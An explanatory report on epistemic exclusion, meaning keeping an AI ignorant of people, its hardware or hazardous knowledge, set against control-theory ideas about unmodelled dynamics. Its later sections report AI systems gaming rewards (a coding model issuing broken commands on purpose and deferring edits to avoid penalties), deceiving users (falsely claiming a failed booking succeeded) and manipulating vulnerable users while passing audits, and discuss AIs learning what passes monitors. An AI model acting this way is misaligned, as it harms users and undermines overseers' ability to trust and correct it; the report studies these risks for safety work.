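# Costs and safety of forbidding an AI from learning about parts of its environment

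## Controllers, models and the idea of keeping an AI ignorant

Developers usually want an AI system to learn as much as it can about its environment. Some AI safety proposals exclude a chosen part of that environment and let the system learn about everything else. This leaves a gap in the system's world model, which is whatever it uses internally to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines the general idea as a limitation that makes an AI either not model some part of reality or model it only in a restricted way. A designer might withhold data, permit only crude models, stop the model from updating, or let the system learn about the excluded part but make it plan as if it had no influence over it.

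One option is to keep an AI from learning about the people who supervise it, because an AI with an accurate model of human psychology can work out which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay about artificial general intelligence, places human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space", so that a modest bug could turn one into the other. Its main example is an AI that designs a transit network for a new city. If the AI has learned what people approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a system designed around this worry. The system may model minds only through an approved class of simple models, but it remains extremely good with material objects and technology. The entry acknowledges that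 the restriction is very severe, and one commenter doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety.

An AI could also be kept ignorant of the machine it runs on. Reinforcement learning trains an agent with a numerical reward, which some physical device has to compute. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a board-game program that tampers with the sensor that counts the score. It lists "adversarial blinding" as one remedy. This training technique penalises an agent for carrying any information about a chosen variable, in this case how its reward comes about. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* goes further and proposes a predictive system with no concept of "me" in its world model. Such a system might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico runs an AI project without ever concluding that it is that project. Users would ask it for the most likely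 course of events in which scientists cure cancer, and then try the cure. According to the proposal, the system has no basis for deception or self-preservation because it has no notion that its answers affect anything. One reader thought such an oracle would probably be safe but objected that "we have no idea how to do this".

Researchers have gone furthest in practice in restricting what models know about weapons. In 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards for the model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) addressed the harder problem of models that anyone can download and retrain, where an attacker can quickly undo safeguards added after the main training. They removed text on dual-use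 biology from the training data, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage, and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on biothreat-related text.

A designer who does any of this accepts a poorer world model in exchange for safety. Control engineers have decades of experience with poor models, because every controller they build is based on an incomplete one.

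### Feedback in a heating system

Control engineering is the study of how to make a machine or process behave as desired despite outside influences. A house with a thermostat has all the parts of a control system. In the vocabulary of the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems*, the house and its radiators are the plant, the thing under control. A sensor (the thermometer) measures the temperature, and an actuator (the valve on the boiler) changes the supply of heat. Between them, the controller applies a control law, the rule that turns readings into valve settings. Disturbances are outside influences on the temperature, such as doors opening, the weather changing or more people coming home.

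The valve changes the temperature, the temperature changes the reading, and the reading changes the valve's position, forming a loop. Using the measured result to correct the next action is called feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on a control textbook's companion site, defines a loop as stable when bounded disturbances produce only bounded errors. An unstable heating system may swing ever more widely between too hot and too cold even though nothing in it is broken.

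One equation describes the house well enough to show what feedback does. Bechhoefer (2005), in *Feedback for physicists*, uses it as his simplest example:

dy/dt = ω₀(u − y)

Here y is how many degrees warmer the house is than the outdoors, and dy/dt is how fast y changes. The heater setting, u, is expressed as the value of y that it would eventually maintain. The temperature therefore moves towards u, more slowly as the gap closes. The constant ω₀ determines how quickly this happens. If 1/ω₀ is one hour, the house closes about 63 per cent of the gap in the first hour.

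The simplest control law makes the heater setting proportional to the error: u = K(r − y), where r is the target temperature, y is the house's temperature and K is the strength of the correction. Suppose it is 0°C outside and the target is 20°C. With K = 9, the house settles at 18°C, where the 2-degree error produces exactly enough heat to keep the house at that temperature. With K = 99, it settles at 19.8°C. The house also approaches its final temperature 1 + K times as quickly as it would without the controller.

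Strong correction also makes up for ignorance about the plant. If the radiators give 10 per cent less heat than the designer expected, a heater with a preset output and no thermometer would leave the house 2 degrees colder than planned. With feedback and K = 9, the house would be only about 0.2 degrees colder, and the controller needs no information about the radiators.

In the equation, no value of K is too large, but real houses have delays that the equation leaves out. Suppose hot water takes ten minutes to travel from the boiler to the radiators. The house is cold, so the controller opens the valve wide, and for ten minutes the thermometer shows no effect. When the temperature reaches the target, the controller closes the valve, but ten minutes' worth of hot water is already in the pipes and the house overheats. The controller then cuts the heat, and the same delay makes the house too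 cold.

Each overshoot is smaller than the last if the correction is weak, and larger if it is strong. The *Control Theory Tutorial* shows the same progression in a simulated system, which approaches its target smoothly when there is no lag, oscillates with shrinking swings when the lag is small, and becomes unstable when the lag is larger. For a house with a one-hour response and a ten-minute delay, the limit is a K of about 10. If the delay doubles, the limit falls to about 5.4, and a K of 9, which worked before, now produces growing swings.

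### Frequency, phase lag and loop gain

Engineers find such a limit by breaking a signal into sine waves of different frequencies and following each wave round the loop. When the heater setting varies as a sine wave, the temperature of the house varies at the same frequency, but by less and somewhat later. Phase lag is this delay expressed as a share of the wave's cycle, with a whole cycle counted as 360 degrees. In the one-hour house, a daily swing comes through at 97 per cent of its size with a lag of 15 degrees. A swing that repeats every ten minutes comes through at under 3 per cent, with a lag of nearly 90 degrees, the most this equation can produce.

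A pure delay, by contrast, leaves the size of the wave unchanged, but it adds a phase lag that grows with frequency without limit. A ten-minute delay hardly matters in a daily cycle but is a quarter of a forty-minute one.

When the lags add up to 180 degrees, the correction arrives half a cycle late and adds heat when the house is already too warm. Whether the temperature keeps oscillating depends on the loop gain, which is how strongly one trip around the loop amplifies a signal at a given frequency. In the house with the ten-minute delay, the total lag reaches 180 degrees for swings that repeat about every 38 minutes. The house shrinks those swings to about a tenth of their size, and a K of 10 restores them to full size, so they continue.

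Engineers record the size and the lag in one complex number for each frequency. They write G for the plant's response and L = KG for the loop gain. A disturbance reaches the output multiplied by 1/(1 + L), so a large L suppresses it. When L equals −1, a signal returns around the loop at full size and half a cycle late. The denominator is then zero, and the loop oscillates by itself.

A feedback loop can oscillate even with no pure delay, as an example in a control text from MIT OpenCourseWare shows. The example has three first-order lags in a row, which might come from a boiler, a radiator and a thermometer in a heavy casing. At one frequency, each lag halves the signal and delays it by 60 degrees, so the signal returns half a cycle late at an eighth of its size. A correction strength of 8 is then enough to sustain an oscillation. An engineer whose model contained only one of the three lags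 would calculate that any strength was safe. Behaviour that the real plant has and the model lacks is called unmodelled dynamics.

### What the model is for

The simple thermostat contains no model of the house, though its designer used one to choose K. More elaborate controllers contain a model because feedback alone responds only after an error has appeared. In Bechhoefer's example, a thermometer outside a building lets the controller add heat before the cold reaches the rooms. The controller uses its model to decide how much heat to add, and a wrong estimate can do harm. Some microscopes, for instance, scan a surface line by line and use each line to predict the next. Where neighbouring lines differ greatly, this prediction makes the result worse than feedback alone would. A model can also estimate things that no sensor measures, such as the temperature inside a wall.

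Planning in AI depends more heavily on models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a model-based agent as using its model to consider which future states a sequence of actions may lead to. If the model omits the supervisors, the agent compares its options without predicting what the supervisors will do.

A fixed controller applies a rule that its designer set in advance. It still responds to the thermometer at every moment, but experience does not change the rule's settings or any model that goes with them. An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters, or its model of the plant, while it runs. If the owner insulates the walls, the fixed controller keeps using a K suited to a draughty house, whereas the adaptive one compares its predictions with the measured temperatures, revises its estimate of ω₀ and changes K to match. That revision is a second feedback loop around the first, and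 it can also become unstable. A language model whose weights no longer change after training is closer to a fixed controller, and an agent that keeps learning while it works is an adaptive one.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

To apply results from control theory to AI, one treats the agent as the controller, the environment as the plant, and the excluded part as unmodelled dynamics. The excluded part is more than a disturbance if it reacts to what the agent does. The Illinois course lists the number of people in the house among a thermostat's disturbances, which is right as long as they come and go for reasons unrelated to the heating. If they open the windows whenever the heating makes them too warm, they are part of the control loop. An AI's supervisors are likewise part of the loop, since they correct, restrict or retrain it in response to what it does. So is the AI's own hardware,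 if heavy computation slows the machine and delays the next action. The weapon case fits less well. A chatbot that has never read about virology does not act on viruses and then observe the result, so theorems about stability have little relevance to it, and the main drawback of the exclusion is that the chatbot can no longer answer some questions.

Even where there is a loop, most of the theorems assume a linear plant, one in which twice the input gives twice the output. Bechhoefer points out that standard control theory covers only linear or nearly linear systems, and that no comparably unified theory exists for the rest. Offices, markets and computer networks are not linear. A figure like the limit of 10 for the house does not apply to them, though strong corrections based on late information probably still cause oscillation.

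Control theory also takes the goal as given. Someone sets the thermostat to 20°C, and a thermometer measures how far off the house is. AI designers often cannot specify what they want so exactly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and might close its eyes instead of cleaning. A thermostat does not search for ways to warm the thermometer while leaving the house cold, so the usual control theorems do not need to rule that out.

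Unlike a house with a thermostat, the supervisors of an AI reason about the system that acts on them. They test the AI, anticipate what it will do and change their behaviour once they learn what it cannot predict. This difference matters least for theorems that hold for every possible reaction up to a stated size, because those theorems do not depend on why the controlled system reacts as it does.

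The motives also differ. A control engineer leaves something out of a model because it is unknown or too complicated, and would include it if that took no extra effort. A designer who forbids an AI from learning something does so because of what the AI might do with the knowledge. Control theory can help estimate how much the omission harms performance and stability, but the claim that it makes an AI safer needs an argument from outside control theory.

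## Four ways to keep an AI from learning something

Suppose an AI runs the heating in an office building and earns a reward for saving energy. Its designer does not want it to learn about the people who work there, and can prevent this in four ways. These leave the AI with quite different beliefs about those people.

To define the four ways, let x be the state of the building, z the state of the people in it, and a the AI's action. A complete world model gives the probability of every possible next state of the building and the people, written P(x′, z′ | x, z, a).

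Withholding means keeping every record of z out of the AI's data. The AI gets no badge counts, camera images or text about office life. It can learn only how the building's next state depends on its present state and the heating, so the effects of what the people do appear as unexplained variation.

Restricting means allowing the AI data about z but limiting the kinds of model it may fit to that data. The designer might let it represent people only as 100-watt heaters that arrive at nine and leave at five. More data will improve its estimate of how many people there are, but its belief about them will stay crude, because no amount of data will teach it that a person opens a window when the room gets hot.

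With freezing, the AI learns about z freely until a cut-off date. After that, its model of the people stays the same while its model of the building keeps improving. The frozen model may have been excellent at the cut-off, but it becomes outdated when people's habits change. If half the staff later start working from home on Fridays, the AI will go on heating the building as if it were full.

Ignoring leaves the model of z complete and current but changes how the AI plans. A planner normally predicts how people would react to each action it is considering. Under ignoring, it predicts how they would react to a default action a₀, such as running the usual heating schedule, and uses that prediction for every action. It replaces P(z′ | x, z, a) with P(z′ | x, z, a₀). The AI knows how people would react to each action but doesn't use that knowledge when it chooses. Counterfactual planning and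 path-specific objectives are two worked-out versions of this idea.

The choice of method matters when there is a plan that the designer would hate. For example, the plan might be to make the offices so cold by three o'clock that people go home early and the last one out turns off the radiators.

| Method | Belief about the people | Prediction for a cold afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | None | Nothing about people, though past cold afternoons may have used less energy |
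| Restricting | Crude | Everyone stays until five |
| Freezing | Accurate at the cut-off date, then stale | Whatever people did before that date |
| Ignoring | Complete and current | People would leave, but the planner counts them as staying |

Under ignoring, the AI gets no credit for driving people out, so it has no reason to try. Freezing protects less, because an AI that learned before the cut-off date that people leave cold rooms still knows enough to use the trick, at least until their habits change. An AI that has never had any data about people might let the offices go cold by accident, notice that the radiators then went off early, and do it again without any concept of a person. A restricted AI could do the same if it recorded the pattern as a fact about the radiators.

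### Epistemic exclusion and the basement

Yudkowsky defines epistemic exclusion by its outcome, in which the AI has no model of the excluded part or only a restricted one, and he leaves the method open. The definition covers mathematical as well as physical facts, and a restricted model counts only if it prevents the AI from making the best possible predictions. Withholding and restricting aim directly at this outcome. Freezing a model arguably qualifies too, since the model loses accuracy as the world changes. Ignoring does not qualify, because the AI still predicts the excluded part as well as it can.

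For an AI that can modify itself, the definition also requires that the AI not want to model the excluded part. Otherwise the AI might remove the exclusion when rewriting its own code, because an AI that values accurate predictions has a reason to remove anything that makes them worse. An exclusion that the AI would leave in place is called reflectively stable, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that nobody had investigated how to build one.

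He illustrated the difficulty by asking how one would make an AI that is very good at predicting the rest of the world but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. He suspected that simple solutions would fail because most facts are linked to many others. To predict everything else, the AI would construct something that was not technically a model of the basement but served as one.

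Suppose the basement contains a pottery kiln. The designer withholds all pictures and descriptions of the room, but the AI still has to predict the household's electricity use. It finds that the house draws an extra three kilowatts for eight hours every other Tuesday night. The most accurate forecast will include an unseen appliance that behaves this way. If the AI also sees deliveries of clay, it can probably infer that the appliance is a kiln.

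A better filter would not remove this conflict, because a perfect forecast of the electricity meter contains everything the meter reveals about the basement. The designer must accept either a worse forecast or an AI that knows something about the kiln. Restricting the AI's model creates the same conflict. If the AI may represent the basement only as a constant load, it can improve its forecast by attributing the Tuesday surge to the kitchen, and the designer then has to restrict its model of the kitchen too.

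Yudkowsky adds that most practical reasons for an exclusion would not require perfection on both sides. How much the AI must be kept from learning depends on what the designer fears. For example, a householder who wants privacy may not mind if the AI knows that something uses three kilowatts, as long as it does not work out what that thing is.

### The mathematician and the number 333

Yudkowsky's other puzzle is about an AI that is a very good mathematician but never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. A quick check called casting out nines shows that it is not prime, because its digits add up to 9 and so 9 divides it (333 = 9 × 37). Yudkowsky asks whether the AI would have to ignore this check whenever it saw 333 written in decimal, and what would happen if someone asked it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1).

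Here there is nothing to withhold, because an AI that can multiply and knows what a prime is can find the answer even if it has never come across the number 333. Freezing does not help either, because arithmetic does not go out of date. Ignoring has no purpose, because no action could change which numbers divide 333.

The last way is to restrict how the AI reasons, but one restriction tends to require others. Suppose the designer wants to keep the AI from learning whether 333 is prime. If the designer blocks the digit check, the AI can still divide by 3. If the designer blocks that too, the AI must either get 3 × 111 wrong or fail to notice what it has just calculated. A less damaging rule would forbid only the last step, asking whether 333 is prime. The AI would then still know the factors and lack only the word "composite" for what they imply.

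The basement is hard to exclude because it has effects elsewhere, and the status of 333 is hard to exclude because it follows from things the AI needs to know. An excluded part can have one of these problems without the other. For example, some alignment researchers worry that an AI might reason about superintelligent systems in distant parts of the universe and let those systems influence it, even though no signal from them has arrived. As with 333, a designer cannot prevent this by withholding data. But Arbital points out that the exclusion should do little damage elsewhere, because there are no visible aliens whose absence from the model would spoil its other predictions. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a later reply, accepts that such an exclusion is logically possible but considers it less practical than making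 the AI resistant to that kind of influence.

### The behaviorist genie

People are much harder to exclude than aliens because they affect nearly everything a useful AI has to predict. Yudkowsky's best-known attempt to exclude them is the behaviorist genie, an AI limited to an approved list of simple models of minds. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to the psychology associated with B. F. Skinner, from a time when, according to Arbital, talking about people's "internal mental details" carried little prestige.

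The restriction is supposed to reduce several dangers at once. The AI would be less able to deceive and manipulate its programmers, and less able to improve itself, since it could not model its own mind in detail either. It would not model distant hostile superintelligences. It would also avoid what Yudkowsky calls mindcrime, simulating a person in such detail that the simulation is itself conscious and can suffer.

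Arbital's entry sketches two designs. In one, the AI has a clean internal structure and may be able to modify itself. When a prediction problem would require modelling a mind, the AI detects this and passes the problem to one of the approved models. This requires a reliable way to detect that the AI is modelling a human. The detector must also catch models of things that humans only partly affect, because an AI that predicts traffic, prices or the electricity meter is indirectly modelling human behaviour. To prevent mindcrime, the designers would also need a test that recognises computations that are definitely not persons. The test must have no loopholes, yet let through enough harmless computations for the AI to work. The restriction must survive any changes the AI makes to itself.

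The alternative is an AI that uses known algorithms and does not improve itself. Its designers develop its abilities one by one and give it little capacity to model people. Human monitors approve each new subject that it starts to model, and they can leave out programmer psychology. This combines restriction with a form of withholding, and it does not require a perfect automatic detector. The weakness is that it takes a lot of human attention. If the AI tries to set up a new model of human behaviour once per second, the monitors face 86,400 decisions a day. They must also make sure that the AI does not model people within a subject they have already approved.

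Neither design would remove the need for other safety work. According to the entry, most of the problem of building a safe genie would remain, including corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment that the exclusion would not make even the remaining problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine an AI that is more or less under control until it starts thinking about people. Such a fault would suggest something deeply wrong that would probably cause trouble in some other way. This objection is serious if the exclusion is meant to prevent manipulation, because an AI with acceptable goals would have little reason to manipulate anyone. It is weaker if the exclusion is meant to prevent mindcrime, where the modelling itself does the harm whatever the AI's goals are.

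### Removing sensors, deleting knowledge and training to refuse

Other safety measures resemble exclusion but change something else. Removing a sensor, for example, stops one stream of observations. Without its cameras, the office AI no longer sees who is in the building, but it may still know from earlier training how office workers behave, and it can infer their presence from the temperature or the lights. Removing the cameras counts as withholding only if the AI never had the information and cannot get it from another source.

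Deletion after training means removing knowledge the system already has. The difficulty depends on where the knowledge is. Many chatbots can look up documents while answering, and a developer who finds something harmful in one of the documents can delete it. Removing harmful patterns from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, would require a precise change to those weights, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* says "we don't know how to do this reliably". This is one reason to filter training data in advance, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did with dual-use biology, though the knowledge may not stay out.

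Training a model to refuse changes its answers but not necessarily its beliefs. A chatbot that declines to explain how to manipulate a supervisor may still have an accurate model of supervisors, and that model can influence everything else it writes. Refusal is a little like ignoring because the system has knowledge that it does not use. But a system that ignores knowledge leaves it out when comparing possible actions, including actions nobody asked about, whereas refusal applies to recognisable requests.

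### What deployed language models still learn

Most deployed language models have fixed weights. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The article considers this an advantage for now, because if every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Fixed weights also keep a model certified. Safety tests, integration tests and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights, so *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of updating a model in use.

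In this report's terms, fixing the weights is a form of freezing, but it applies to everything the model learned in training, not just a chosen part. The model's beliefs go stale, as other frozen beliefs do. In an example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a coding assistant whose training ended in January does not know about software libraries released in March.

A system with fixed weights can still learn. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish systems by where they keep what they learn after release. A completely frozen system treats every query as if it were the first. Some systems learn within a conversation but lose what they learned when it ends. Others write notes to an external store and read them in later conversations. A system may also change its own weights in response to experience. Learning within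 a conversation and stored memory are both widely used, while automatic weight changes are mostly still a research subject.

Stored memory is often about an AI's users, whom a behaviorist genie must not model in detail. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes how ChatGPT remembers details about its users and how the programming tool Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Even if a designer permanently fixed the weights of such a system, it would still learn about its supervisor from its stored memory.

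Learning of this kind can greatly improve performance. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 9 billion parameters a series of related tasks in each of four environments, such as repairing one code library or correcting queries to one financial database. They scored its attempts at each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier ones. Without learning, the model succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. When they put records of its earlier attempts into its context, the text that the model reads before acting, success rose to 49.4 per cent. Updating the weights as well raised it to only 51.6 per cent. At least for this small model, nearly all of the improvement was possible without changing the weights.

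Once the model had experience to draw on, it looked up less about its environment. This saved time, but the model also often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its own work. Updating the weights by reinforcement learning partly restored these checks.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) turned each episode of an agent's work into short plain-language rules and stored them in an external memory. Both models they tested succeeded more often as the memory filled up, and each also did better when it read the other's rules. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, but they have released their data and software. If an agent stores the rule that a certain reviewer never reads the appendix, designers can find and delete it, which they could not do if the rule were in the model's weights. But another model that reads the same memory can also learn the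 rule, even if its designers withheld all information about reviewers.

The strongest models have recently become much better at learning from practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Ou writes that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

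Learning in the weights has advanced less evenly. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models taught twenty facts one after another could recite a new fact more easily than use it. Varied training examples helped more than strict repetition. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods and finds that reinforcement learning during use adapts best when facts change, though noisy rewards can make it learn the wrong thing. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) describes models that edit their own weights. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that such methods may mature sooner than most people expect, which would undermine safety research that assumes frozen weights.

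One commercial product already comes close to continual learning. Cursor retrains its programming model, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. It collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result before release. Each version is fixed while people use it, so Pacchiardi and colleagues would not count this as continual learning in their sense. Over a week, though, successive versions adapt to users much as an adaptive controller adapts to the system it controls.

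Cursor trains its model, Composer, on real users because it can simulate a computer fairly well, but the person directing the model is the hardest thing to simulate. In one comparison, the retrained model's edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The model also found gaps in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, and Composer learned to issue a broken one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward to correct both habits. A designer who wanted to keep a model from learning about its users would have to give up this kind of training, because the model learns from users' reactions.

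## The argument that ignorance makes an AI safer

Designers who withhold, restrict or freeze an AI's knowledge all rely on the same argument for safety. It has four premises, and any of them can be false even if the others are true.

1. The harms that the designer fears require a detailed model of the excluded part. This premise fails if the AI could do the same damage with a crude model or with no model at all.
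2. The AI really lacks that model. This fails if it can work out the missing facts from the data it still has.
3. The AI can still do its job. This fails if the job depends on predicting the excluded part, in which case people will probably switch to an AI without the exclusion.
4. Acting in ignorance does no comparable harm. This fails if the AI hurts people because it could not foresee how they would react.

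A premise can also be partly true. Suppose an AI with full knowledge of people has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If half of that risk requires a detailed model of people, and the exclusion works four times out of five, ignorance removes 4 percentage points (10 × 0.5 × 0.8). If blunders made in ignorance add 1 point, the final risk is 7 per cent. But if only a tenth of the original risk required a detailed model, the exclusion would remove just 0.8 points, and the blunders would bring the final risk to 10.2 per cent, slightly higher than with full knowledge.

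These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on whether the feared harms require detailed knowledge. It is easy to believe that making weapons requires such knowledge, because a chatbot that knows no virology cannot explain how to make a virus more contagious. It is less obvious that misleading people requires detailed knowledge of them, because some ways of doing it require hardly any.

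### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue for keeping people out of an AI's world model. Their main argument uses the example of an AI that designs a city's transit network. Its engineers are not certain that it is safe, so they run it in isolation on data from imaginary cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and statistics. The engineers must then decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

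The engineers' approval of a design is stronger evidence that the design is good if the AI doesn't know what they approve of. Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and the engineers approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If the AI knows only about transport, its bad designs contain ordinary mistakes, and the engineers might approve 10 per cent of them. An approved design then has a 90 per cent chance of being good. If the AI has also learned what impresses engineers, its bad designs will tend to be impressive, and the engineers might approve 60 per cent of them. An approved design then has only a 60 per cent chance of being good.

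The AI doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone for this to happen. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject. As such a student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of what the student knows.

Excluding people does not make the check fully independent. When the engineers reject a strange design, they debug the AI and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure from an AI that models approval, because such an AI can aim for approval in every design it considers, while debugging only selects between versions. The AI also needs to know something about people, such as where they live and when they travel, to produce any design that deserves approval.

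Their other main argument is that a programming error does more damage in a system that knows what people value. If an error reversed the AI's goal, an AI meant to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, while an AI whose goal was a detailed description of human happiness might be very good at making people miserable.

OpenAI once had a minor accident of this kind when a bug reversed the reward for a language model it was training on human ratings. The bug also reversed a second term in the training, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished. They could then fix the bug, but the danger is much greater with an AI that pursues a fixed goal and that nobody can stop.

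Kumar and Garrabrant use the same reasoning when they worry that a modest bug could turn human modelling into manipulation. Engineers who make mistakes end up with a system slightly different from the one they intended, so they want every system close to the intended one to be safe too. An AI that knows only about trains would have to learn a great deal about people before it could manipulate them.

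Kumar and Garrabrant add that an AI that cares about people can be blackmailed with threats to harm them. If it would give up a lot to prevent suffering, someone can profit by threatening to cause suffering. This is a poor reason to prefer an AI with no concern for people, because such an AI might harm them even if nobody blackmails it.

Their last two points, the danger of mindcrime and the risk that a model of a person might contain something with goals of its own, are weaker. The second risk arises because a search for the best way to predict a planner can find a program that plans, but Kumar and Garrabrant think that modelling people raises this risk only slightly. A rough model of when commuters travel would pose neither danger, so both points are reasons to keep an AI's models of people crude rather than to keep it completely ignorant of people.

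### Honest answers and predicted answers

Christiano, who doubted the value of the behaviorist genie, considers a narrower use of ignorance in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. Developers often train an AI to answer questions by rewarding it when a human judge thinks the answer is right. The AI can earn this reward by reporting what it believes, or by predicting what the judge would say. The difference matters when the AI knows more than the judge. If its sensors detect a crack in a bridge and no inspector has found the crack, an honest AI will say the bridge is unsafe, but an AI that predicts the inspector's answer will say it is safe.

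Whether an AI learns to be honest or to predict the judge may depend on which is easier to learn. An AI with a good model of people can reuse it to predict the judge. If the developers hide information about people, prediction becomes harder, and the AI might learn to be honest instead.

Christiano doubts that this would work well enough. Some information about people will get through, because anything people have made reveals something about how they think. The AI can also learn about people from the training itself. From enough questions and approved answers, it can infer how people picture the world, and then report what they would conclude about the bridge from what they can see. Hiding other information about people would not prevent this.

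He also objects more generally to "security through obscurity", where safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He would rather find a training method that produces honest answers even if the AI understands people and its own training very well. Such a method would make ignorance unnecessary even if manipulation requires a model of people, since an AI can have the model and not misuse it. Christiano would reconsider hiding information if everything else failed, but he wrote that he was "not nearly that desperate yet".

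### What oversight teaches an AI about people

Keeping an AI ignorant of people also makes the AI harder to supervise. Developers who want an AI to design faster transistors could reward it only for how fast each design switches. Switching speeds contain almost no information about people, but rewarding speed alone lets the AI use any kind of reasoning, including kinds nobody understands. Alternatively, human supervisors can read the AI's reasoning and reward the steps they consider sound. This gives them some influence over how the AI thinks, but it also teaches the AI what they notice and find convincing.

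A strict exclusion therefore prevents the developers from giving feedback on the AI's reasoning, even though that feedback could do a lot to make the AI safe. They exchange a risk of manipulation for a risk that the AI learns to reason in a way they would have rejected if they had been able to judge it.

How much an AI learns about people from its supervisors' feedback depends on its job. For an AI that designs transistors, this feedback might be the main source of information about people. An AI that writes advertisements already learns about people from every sale, so the feedback adds little. The conflict between ignorance and oversight is therefore strongest in physics and engineering, where an AI could most easily do without a model of people.

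Exclusion does make one kind of supervision easier. An AI that works with people has many innocent reasons to think about them, and a monitor may not be able to tell whether it is trying to explain something or to manipulate someone. If an AI only designs transistors, any reasoning about people is suspicious, so the monitor can look for that subject instead of judging motives. This advantage depends on developers not rewarding the AI for reasoning that passes the monitor, because such rewards would again teach it about its supervisors.

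This protection probably works best for systems that are only somewhat more capable than people. An AI that wants more computing power has a reason to find out who controls it, and a far more capable one might learn what it needs very quickly.

### Models that learn which users to manipulate

Experiments give some idea of how much an AI has to know before it can manipulate someone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

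In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users with problems such as gambling or drug addiction. Some of these users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings when the therapist encouraged the harmful habit. The model received notes on each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits, because a model that can tell people apart can harm a few of them and still pass a general test.

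However, the knowledge the model needed was very simple. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned that users who liked red would reward harmful advice and users who liked blue would not. It learned this faster than it had learned to exploit the descriptions of gullible users, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

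In another version, the model had no notes and both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so it could identify the gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and in 20 per cent of conversations with other users. Without personal notes, the model still targeted gameable users, but less accurately, so more of the harm fell on users who did not want it.

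The result would probably be better if gameable users were rare, because a model that cannot tell users apart gains from giving everyone harmful advice only if enough of them reward it. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about the paid raters who judge a model's answers. The model usually knows nothing about the rater, so it cannot exploit that person's weaknesses.

An AI with no information about individual users can still learn tricks that work on most people. In one experiment, a model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give low ratings when they heard about it, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit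 New York in such weather. Both tricks rely only on people's general preference for good news.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar habits. Because the users were simulated, it is impossible to estimate how often this would happen with real ones. Composer developed a milder habit, putting off risky edits, when it was trained on real programmers, and it probably didn't need a detailed theory of them either.

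### How much persuasion depends on knowing the listener

Large experiments with real people support the same conclusion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Some models received the participant's initial rating and an explanation of it. In other versions, the researchers used these and nine other facts, such as age and party, to train the model or to select its most persuasive replies.

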